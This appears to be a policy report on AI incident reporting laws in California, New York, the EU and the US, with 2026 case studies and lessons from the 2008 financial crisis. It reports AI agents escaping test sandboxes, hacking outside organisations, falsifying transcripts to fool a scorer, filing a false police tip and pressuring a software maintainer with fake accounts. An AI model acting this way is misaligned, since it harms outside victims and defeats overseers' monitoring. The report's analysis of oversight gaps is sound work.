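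These are the broadest official definitions in the United States, but no one has to use them. The federal government asks for reports of agents that escape a test without hurting anyone but doesn't require them, while California can require reports mostly after someone has been hurt. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal guidance document as an alternative to the state's rules. If Cal OES decided that the federal practices met the standard, a developer that chose to follow them would violate California law by breaking them. There is no sign that Cal OES plans to do this.

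The agencies are still working out who is responsible for what. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's November bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, listed sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### Sharing alerts among companies and countries

Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, arranged an agreement under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how the agreement is implemented and used unclear. A rival that receives a warning may be the recipient best able to understand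 it and can check its own models for the same fault, but it is not responsible for making the sender fix anything.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A signatory that receives an alert has no stated obligation to act on it, although it would learn of the incident sooner than it might from the news.

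### Public databases

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, established the AI Incident Database, where anyone can look up past AI failures. Volunteers and members of the public submit cases, mostly from press coverage, and editors sort them. The database held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards from news stories.

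These collections help researchers find patterns, and nobody can withhold them under a trade-secrets exemption. However, they depend on someone having made the incident public, so they cover events inside developers' own laboratories least well. They also don't send their reports to any particular institution. An entry about a faulty medical chatbot does not go to a health regulator with a request for a reply, and the database's editors could not require a reply if it did.

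*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published in 2024 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports in one framework. It also called for an agency to investigate AI incidents and make safety recommendations. States have since required some reporting, but no such agency exists.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

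The public learned about the major incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, government testers, breached companies and developers' voluntary disclosures, as GovAI points out. None of those is a mandatory reporting channel. The brief's seven recommendations each identify something missing from the current rules:

1. **Make near misses reportable.** The EU's definition requires harm, and so do three of the four Californian categories.
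2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** SB 53 does include internal use, but its demand for injury or catastrophe excludes most of what goes wrong there.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.** At present the developer usually investigates itself. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules did not require an outside inquiry.
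4. **Make it easier to trace an agent to its source.** A company under attack from an agent may be unable to tell whose it is, and so whom to call.
5. **Specify what data developers must keep.** SB 53 makes them keep unredacted copies of redacted publications for five years, but has no such rule for the logs that would show what an agent did.
6. **Test safe harbours for candid, early reports.** A safe harbour would give a company some legal protection for what it discloses.
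7. **Require plans to fix failures, and follow them up.** Authorities would check that developers had made the changes, and other companies would learn the lessons.

The first six would mostly improve the supply of warnings, so a legislature could adopt them all and have a much better-informed office that still had no obligation to respond. Only the seventh deals with what happens after a report arrives, and it puts the main burden on the developer. An official would still have to follow up, and that official would come closer to being responsible for the warning than anyone at Cal OES is now.

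Hoefer explains why the sixth may be necessary. A good report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. Without some protection, a company's lawyers have reason to make each report as short and uninformative as the law permits, and SB 53 permits quite a short one. But an overly generous safe harbour would let a careless company escape liability by promptly reporting what went wrong.

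### The case for narrow thresholds

There are reasonable arguments for requiring developers to report only grave events. Agents now carry out huge numbers of tasks, and some agents regularly test the limits of their instructions. If developers had to report every near miss within 72 hours, the few officials reading the reports could overlook an important one. Cal OES must review every developer report it receives, so a wider definition of what must be reported would immediately increase its workload.

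Narrow definitions are also easier to apply. People can usually agree on whether someone was injured, but they may argue at length over whether a failed escape presented a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. If companies can be fined for failing to report, that uncertainty could lead them to report everything or to look less carefully for incidents. A duty that begins at discovery already gives developers some reason not to search their own logs thoroughly, and a broader duty would give them more.

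These arguments are strong against treating a near miss like a death, but weaker against collecting reports of near misses at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws lessons from nine case studies in safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, which a regulator could combine. Large developers could list near misses in the confidential risk summaries they already send Cal OES, which would not create a new deadline or a surge of urgent reports.

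Under the narrow definition, most warnings arrive after the harm. An injury report can prevent a second injury, but people usually want a warning system to help prevent the first one.

### The channels under the six-question test

| Question | California: Cal OES | New York: DIGIT (from January 2027) | EU: AI Office | US federal bodies | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite addressee? | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part: three agencies invite reports, and the task force's system is unfinished | No |
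| Duty to record it? | In effect, through the reporting channel and yearly summary | In effect, in the same way | No express duty, though reports arrive in writing | No | No; editors choose to |
| Duty to assess it? | Yes, for developers' reports | Yes, for developers' reports | No express duty | No | No |
| Duty to act or give reasons, and by when? | No | No, but must consider telling the attorney general | No | No | No |
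| Power to act? | Can pass reports on, but cannot order a fix | Can pass reports on, but cannot order a fix | Yes: can demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall a model, and fine | The task force has none by statute; some of its leaders' agencies do | No |
| Does anyone check? | In part: yearly summary to the legislature and governor from January 2027 | In part: yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028 | No specific check on its handling of reports | No formal check | No |

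## Who answered the AI incidents of 2026

No office that receives AI incident reports has to act on them or explain why it hasn't. An office can still do more than the law requires, and the incidents of 2026 gave several governments a reason to. In each case below, an AI agent acted on an outsider's system without the owner's consent. Officials usually learned of it from the company responsible, and sometimes only months later.

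### What OpenAI noticed in May

OpenAI had evidence of problems with its agents about seven weeks before the public did. In May and June it was training several research models that it did not plan to release, and many of the agents involved were supposed to work alone and offline. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

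On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, closed one route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the messages. The leaders of the response did not know about the board or grasp why it mattered. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July agents had set up a new board.

OpenAI controlled the models completely and had engineers who could have worked out what was going on. The tests continued because the group that had to respond did not learn enough from the group that had seen the warning sign. A law requiring OpenAI to report such events to a regulator might not have helped at that stage, because the people running the response did not yet know what they had to report.

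In August, OpenAI staff described the May activity at Black Hat, a security conference, according to Fortune (2026). The company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signs.

### Hugging Face caught the intruders first

Between 10 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were taking a test of hacking ability, and many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

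Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help. On 16 July it published a notice and said it had told law enforcement, although it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The notice described more than 17,000 automated actions.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after that notice. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster there. On 20 July the company linked the activity to Hugging Face, and on 21 July it informed Hugging Face and the public.

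For five days, the police had a report of a crime but did not know who was behind it, and the company that could have told them did not realise it was involved. GovAI's proposal for traceable agents is meant to solve this problem. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

The first disclosure was also incomplete. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems. The second figure covers possible access and probably a longer period, so the two are not directly comparable. Even so, an official who relied on the July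 account would have badly underestimated how many outsiders might need a warning.

### California decides it has nothing to receive

On 10 August a California State Assembly committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

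Cal OES was clearly right about the three categories that require physical injury or a catastrophe. The fourth category, deception that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, is harder to judge. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cited the safety evaluation OpenAI was running as a reason the law did not apply. But the statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack.

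Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent had run. The agents did this to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators saw no stated intent to fool a human. Whether this subverted OpenAI's "monitoring" and whether it made a catastrophe materially more likely are both matters of judgment. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The existence of a test does not settle the question, though Cal OES may well have reached the right answer.

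The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was unimpressed with the law as a whole. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation. If Cal OES is right about the threshold, Bonta cannot use SB 53 to sue OpenAI for failing to report the attack. The law would still let him pursue the company if it broke its own published safety framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk. Members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

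Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. It would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, and since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom's office defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law's required yearly review does not cover its definition of a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to decide on their own to revisit that definition.

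### An independent inquiry on OpenAI's terms

The best outside account of the attack came from two employees of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them work in its offices for a total of six days. They took no payment and saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry:

- The investigators could examine events only from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the last week of that period. This excluded the signs in May and the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself.
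- They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to prevent another.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms.

OpenAI's right to remove information seems to have done little damage. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals noted in their report, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

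The limits on subject matter were a bigger problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, thought the researchers did a good job but said that their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". An accident investigator would ask early on what the company knew in May and why it carried on. The inquiry's findings about the agents can be accurate without answering those questions.

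No one had to commission even this limited inquiry. The investigators said it set an excellent precedent, and it is better than a company's unsupported word, but a developer that dislikes the result can decline to repeat it. The UN panel's September brief relied partly on this inquiry, so it also lacked an outside examination of how OpenAI had managed the early signs.

### The EU asks for more

The EU's inquiry also covers Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. According to Faisal, the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the models with internet access they should not have had. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that it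 told the public on 31 July.

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed EU officials of their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

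The AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews, and responded with formal requests for information. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

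On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), who relays the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, proceedings could open in December or slip to January. But the Commission's spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

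Unlike Cal OES, which had no power to do so, the AI Office read what the companies sent, found it inadequate and demanded more. But more than four months after the Commission confirmed its talks with the companies, it had neither opened a case nor announced that it would not.

### Did the AI Act require a report at all?

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree over whether it had to. They disagree partly about the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires actual harm of certain kinds. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the attack arguably falls outside the definition because it caused none of those harms. The Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

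In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead that OpenAI did have to report this attack, but they warn that the Act may not cover future incidents. The EU's code of practice supports a broad reading of the Act, since developers who follow it must report serious cybersecurity breaches. But the code is voluntary, and a court might decide that it goes further than the Act.

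The other part of the argument concerns Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This part could matter far more, because both companies' agents escaped during tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the Act does not apply to them, however broadly it defines a serious incident.

According to Faisal, Commission officials think the exemption no longer covers a test once an escaped agent affects people outside the laboratory, such as Hugging Face's users in the EU. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

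This reading fits common sense, since a test that breaks into another company is no longer only a test. But the exemption describes an activity and when it happens, and does not obviously depend on the activity's outcome. A company could also object that it cannot know in advance whether an exempt test will become a regulated one.

The companies' defence may be weaker for one of the models involved. OpenAI's most active agents ran on an internal research model that it never meant to release, so the exemption fits them well. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and they copied some of Hugging Face's private data to a public page. OpenAI's first statement distinguished GPT-5.6 Sol from the "pre-release" model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption would be harder to apply to those agents' part in the attack.

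Because OpenAI chose to report, the AI Office did not have to settle any of this in July. The next developer may read Article 2(8), conclude that it has no duty to report, and not do so. A formal case would be useful partly because it could settle whether that duty exists.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox.

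It is unclear when an official with any responsibility for the portal read the message. A general inbox may receive complaints, spam and questions about opening hours, and the person who sorts it may not recognise a security notice from an American AI company. OpenAI was free to choose the address, whereas a coroner in England would have had to look for a recipient senior enough to act.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As the headline suggests, his government was planning tighter control of AI by November.

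OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, instead of waiting to complete an internal investigation. An early warning lets the owner of a breached system change passwords and check its records while the facts are still uncertain, although early findings are often wrong and a false alarm wastes the recipient's time. New York's reporting law also applies before the facts are certain, because its clock starts at a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

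The Australian government responded about three months after the breach, and much of its anger was about the delay. An apology makes another delay more embarrassing for OpenAI, but it doesn't set a deadline or establish who in the government should receive the next message.

### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic's disclosures in October prompted the fastest official response of the year. On 9 October the company reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

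In one case, a model under test submitted visa applications to the State Department. By 13 October, the White House's new AI task force had told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that the visa applications prompted this directive, which was the task force's first action. Gold calls it a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over developers.

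The visa applications did much less damage than the attack on Hugging Face, but they drew a quick response. This may be partly because the agents had affected a federal department this time, and its officials already understood why that mattered. The timing also helped, because President Trump had announced the task force only five days before Anthropic's disclosure and its leaders were presumably looking for cases to take on.

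The directive came quickly, but companies are free to ignore it. The AI Office took months to come close to opening a formal case, though that case could end in a fine.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police drew a much weaker response. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted invented information to a police website for tips about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam, and Anthropic did not notice the submission until late September. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

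The spam filter limited the harm, but a more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. The police could complain, but they have no authority over how Anthropic tests its models. Anthropic described the overall impact of its models' actions as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a more concrete remedy than any official had required.

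### A government test that reached a real project

In July, UK AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards switched off when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The model then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI says no harm resulted.

The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved this way. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance of the harm does not explain the behaviour. UK AISI published these results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe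 form of dishonesty".

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The replays alone cannot show whether the models became better behaved or better at recognising a test.

It is unclear who told the maintainer, or when. UK AISI ran the test and Anthropic made the model, and either could reasonably have expected the other to contact the maintainer. The reporting laws in California and the EU would not have resolved this, because they put the duty on developers and neither requires a government body that tests a model to warn the people it affects.

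A British or American software maintainer would face the same gap whenever someone other than the developer runs a test. Anthropic's three break-ins in July occurred during evaluations with an outside partner. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during another laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, as Fischer and Presta recount. The tester may be the first to see what has happened, but the developer has the legal duty to report it, if anyone has one.

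### The cases side by side

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta judged that no escape had yet clearly met the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident.

| Event | Detection | Notification | Recipient | Legal duty to report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI saw early signs in late May; Hugging Face caught the intrusion in July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | Police, Hugging Face, the public and the AI Office | Not under SB 53, according to Cal OES; disputed under the AI Act | California investigation; EU formal case in preparation |
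| Anthropic's models access three organisations | July, in a review of past tests | 27 July to the organisations; 31 July to the public | The organisations, the public and EU officials | Disputed under the AI Act | EU formal case in preparation |
| OpenAI's agent breaches the Medicare portal | About a month before OpenAI's email | September | A general public inbox | No clear US federal duty | OpenAI's apology; Australia plans tighter control |
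| Anthropic's model files visa applications | Date unclear | 9 October, in a public report | The public | No clear US federal duty | Federal directive within days, without legal force |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | Late September | About two months after the tip | Philadelphia police | No clear US federal duty | Police complaint; Anthropic suspends internet access in its tests |
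| Claude Mythos 5 targets a software project in a UK AISI test | Date unclear | Public accounts in October | The public; notice to the maintainer unclear | None on UK AISI under SB 53 or the AI Act | Separate reports by UK AISI and Anthropic |
| Gemini hacks three companies in an outside test | Date unclear | Nearly two months later | The public, after a newspaper asked | No clear US federal duty | Google's belated disclosure |

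### Incidents that nobody disclosed

These cases are a biased sample of what went wrong in 2026. Each became public because a victim noticed, a journalist asked questions, or a developer or tester chose to publish. The table would miss an incident that the victim didn't notice and the developer didn't disclose.

In July KQED pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had failures they didn't disclose. Incidents involving Meta and Google have since become public. Mission Local also cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

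The number of known cases is weak evidence of which developer is most careless, because it depends partly on whether each developer searched for them. Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching through 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. A rival that never searched would have found none and might look safer. Anthropic's rate covers only its cybersecurity tests and only the break-ins its reviewers could recognise, so it would be a mistake to apply it to agents in general.

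The publicly known cases probably make governments look more responsive than they are, because officials cannot respond to incidents they never hear about. But Cal OES may have acted on confidential reports, in which case the public record would leave out some official responses. Its first yearly summary might show whether it received any such reports.

Employees could reveal some of the rest. The Commission has opened confidential channels where they can report suspected breaches of the AI Act, according to JURIST. An engineer who saw agents evade their restrictions during training, as a team at OpenAI did in May, could now tell the Commission directly. But if Article 2(8) exempts the training, there may be no breach to report.

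## Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19

The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 both came after years of warnings. Official inquiries have since examined who received those warnings and what the recipients did. Outsiders can rarely see this information for warnings about AI.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress created in 2009, concluded in 2011 that the financial crisis was avoidable and that people had "ignored or discounted" the signs of it. Ignoring a warning is a different failure from discounting it, because someone who discounts a warning has at least considered it.

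### The appraisers' petition

Before a bank lends money against a house, an appraiser estimates its value so the bank can judge whether the house would cover the loan if the borrower stopped paying. During the American housing boom, many lenders quickly sold their loans to investors. A high estimate helped these lenders make the loan, while the investors bore most of the risk that the estimate was wrong.

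From 2000 to 2007 a coalition of appraisers' organisations circulated a petition accusing lenders of pressing appraisers to inflate their estimates and of "blacklisting honest appraisers". The coalition delivered it to officials in Washington with the names and addresses of 11,000 appraisers, according to the commission (quoted in Black, 2014). The commission also cited surveys in which the share of appraisers who had felt pressure to inflate their estimates rose from 55% in 2003 to 90% in 2006. Reporters at the Center for Public Integrity obtained copies of lenders' blacklists, which contained thousands of names.

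The petition was strong evidence because the signers had seen the practice themselves and gave their names even though lenders could stop hiring them. It could not show how many estimates were too high or by how much, but a regulator with access to the loan files could have checked.

In 2005 the four federal bank regulators advised lenders not to let their sales staff choose appraisers. William Black, a former bank regulator, therefore slightly overstates the case in New Economic Perspectives' *Two sentences that explain the crisis and how easy it was to avoid* (2013) when he argues that the federal banking agencies did nothing about the petition because their leaders were hostile to regulation. Washington Mutual, a large mortgage lender, hired an outside company to choose its appraisers. In 2007 New York's attorney general sued that company, alleging that it had let the bank's sales staff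 pick appraisers who would produce high enough values. The regulators had identified a sensible remedy, but nobody had to reply to the petitioners or tell them whether the remedy was working.

### The FBI's warning about mortgage fraud

In September 2004 Chris Swecker, who led the FBI's criminal investigations, told reporters that mortgage fraud had "the potential to be an epidemic". According to Mother Jones' *The Mortgage Meltdown* (2008), he added that the FBI thought it could prevent a problem as damaging as the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of American lenders had failed.

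On 7 October Swecker gave a House subcommittee a fuller account. In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Chris Swecker* (2004), he said that lenders often sold mortgages to investors or used them as collateral. He warned that if fraud spread unchecked, it would put financial institutions at risk and hurt the stock market, and that investors might demand higher returns on mortgage-backed securities. He did not predict a general financial collapse, although Claims Journal's *Commission Presses U.S. AG Holder on FBI's Mortgage Fraud Focus* (2010) described his warning as a prediction of one.

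Swecker wanted to require the whole mortgage industry to report fraud, with a safe harbour for those who did. Banks already had to report suspicious activity to the Treasury's financial crimes office, but many mortgage lenders were not banks and had no such duty. The FBI therefore did not know how much fraud there was, though it knew that industry insiders had taken part in schemes responsible for 80% of reported losses.

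Even in these partial figures, reports of suspected mortgage fraud rose 20-fold between 1996 and 2005 and then more than doubled by 2009, according to a passage from the commission in Emptywheel's *Working Thread on FCIC Report* (2011). Some of the rise may reflect more diligent reporting, but banks also left cases out. A former fraud analyst at Wells Fargo told the commission that the bank had not reported hundreds of cases she knew of and that it funded at least half the loans she had flagged.

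The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *All In*, the chapter containing that testimony, also describes what happened to Swecker's requests. Congress did not make the other lenders report. The FBI director's office, the Justice Department or the White House budget office cut his requests for more money. The FBI was moving agents from financial crime to counterterrorism, a reasonable priority after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the commission that he had hired more people to fight fraud but had not received everything he asked for.

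Several federal and state bodies investigated mortgage fraud, but the FBI wrote in its 2007 report on the subject that "no single regulatory agency is charged with monitoring this crime". The subcommittee could have proposed a reporting law, but it did not, and it did not have to tell Swecker why.

The subcommittee may also have underestimated the danger. According to the U.S. House of Representatives record of the hearing, one participant spoke of possible losses of "hundreds of millions of dollars". An executive at a fraud-detection company later estimated that fraudulent loans made from 2005 to 2007 had cost their holders $112 billion. Her business gave her some interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of her estimate would have been far more than the losses mentioned at the hearing.

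In January 2010 Attorney General Eric Holder told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) that he would find out whether anyone had acted on the warning. The commission then sent him the question in writing and asked for an answer by 26 February (FCIC, 2010). This may have been the first deadline anyone set for a reply, more than five years after the warning. In 2012 the Treasury required non-bank lenders to report suspected mortgage fraud.

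### Rajan's paper and the IMF

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He began by saying that these were his personal views, according to the text of his remarks, *The Greenspan Era* (2005).

Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, accepted that modern finance had spread risk more widely and made the world better off on balance, but he worried about investment managers' incentives. Managers earned more for beating their rivals, which encouraged them to take risks that pay slightly more in most years but occasionally cause heavy losses. They also had reason to copy one another, because a manager who loses money along with everyone else is less likely to be blamed. If many firms took the same hidden risk, they might all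 need to sell at once, when there would be few buyers. Rajan suggested paying managers in a way that made them share in later losses.

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded publicly to Rajan within hours, defending what he called the "Greenspan doctrine". In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) wrote that Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, believed deeply in the benefits of private interest and technological change. Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, also rejected the premise of Rajan's paper.

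Few warnings get such a prompt reply from someone so well placed to act. But Kohn was there to discuss a conference paper, and he had no duty to say what evidence would change his mind or to revisit the question a year later.

The IMF was also supposed to give warnings, through regular reviews of its members' economies that it calls surveillance. Members must take part in these reviews but may ignore the advice. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Progress Report to the IMFC* (2011) said that surveillance from 2004 to 2007 "fell short in warning member countries" about the growing dangers. The office's full evaluation, *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), blamed groupthink and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. It also found that staff had little incentive to disagree with the prevailing view.

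The IMF had a duty to watch for risks, and its own chief economist had described some of them. Requiring governments to respond to the IMF's warnings would have achieved little in those years, because the IMF gave few.

### What the Federal Reserve concluded

US government officials also gave warnings. In March 2005, Richard Brown, chief economist of the agency that insures American bank deposits, wrote that the situation was starting to look like "a credit-induced boom in housing" that could end in a "systemic bust".

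That June the Fed assessed the risk from housing and misjudged it. Its interest-rate committee heard five presentations on housing and mortgages, and one presenter argued that the mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, later told the commission that most of the committee saw only a moderate chance that trouble in housing would spread to financial institutions.

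The Fed could also have acted. A 1994 law let it set standards for all mortgage lenders, including those that were not banks, but it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, long after the worst loans had been made. The commission called the Fed's failure to set standards earlier the "prime example" of inaction, and rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system.

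Four of the commission's ten members dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, objected in *Dissenting Statement* that the majority had largely ignored the global nature of the crisis, since Europe had a credit bubble too. This is good reason to doubt that stricter American regulators alone would have prevented the crisis. It does not excuse the Fed for leaving its mortgage powers unused, because better loans could have reduced the losses even if a crisis had still happened.

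### Britain's three authorities

Britain divided responsibility for financial stability among three bodies. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2009) describes how a memorandum of understanding allotted the work:

- The **Bank of England** kept "a broad overview of the system as a whole" and oversaw payment systems.
- The **Financial Services Authority (FSA)** authorised and supervised individual banks and other firms.
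- The **Treasury** was responsible for the structure of regulation and the legislation behind it. If a problem threatened the whole system, the Bank and the FSA decided whether to alert the Treasury.

The Bank published its overview twice a year in a financial stability report. In 2006 and 2007 it warned that investors were accepting unusually low returns for taking risks, and that British banks were relying more on money borrowed in the markets and less on customers' deposits. But in April 2007 it still judged the financial system to be highly resilient, so an executive who wanted reassurance could find it in the same report as the warning.

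No rule required anyone to reply to these reports. The FSA could have told a particular bank to rely less on market funding, but its former chairman, Callum McCarthy, told the Lords committee that it had concentrated on individual institutions. The Bank of England could see the broader pattern but could not order banks to act on it. It also cut its financial stability staff from 150–160 in 2003 to 110–120.

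In June 2009, after Parliament had given the Bank of England a statutory objective for financial stability, Governor Mervyn King compared the Bank to a church whose congregation attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between. He thought the objective was of little use without new powers, because warnings rarely persuade people to give up something that looks highly profitable.

The three authorities had an early warning from their own 2004 exercise, which tested how they would handle a failing bank and identified gaps in the law, according to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). In The Independent's *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*, Edward Leigh, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, said the Treasury's lack of preparation had been evident since 2004 but "nothing much was done".

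Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, depended heavily on market funding, which dried up in August 2007. On 12 September the Bank of England's minutes recorded that the past month had "proven the sense and strength of the tripartite framework", according to the Chartered Management Institute's *BoE management was ill prepared for economic crisis, minutes show*. The next evening the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Queues formed outside its branches the next day, according to the Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, and Britain had its first run on a retail bank since Victorian times. The run ended only when the government guaranteed the deposits.

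In January 2008 the committee put most of the blame on Northern Rock's directors. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its regulatory duty, and that the arrangements between the three authorities lacked "a clear leadership structure". Its summary, also titled *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, still advised against dismantling those arrangements.

In July 2009 the Treasury Committee said more bluntly, in *Banking Crisis* (2009), that it had not been clear who was in charge. Each authority had interpreted its job narrowly, so necessary actions "fell between three stools". Nobody had been formally responsible for financial stability before the crisis, and the committee thought that giving five bodies responsibility since then had made things no clearer. It wanted the Treasury to design a system with an answer to the question "Who gets fired?" if another crisis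 occurred.

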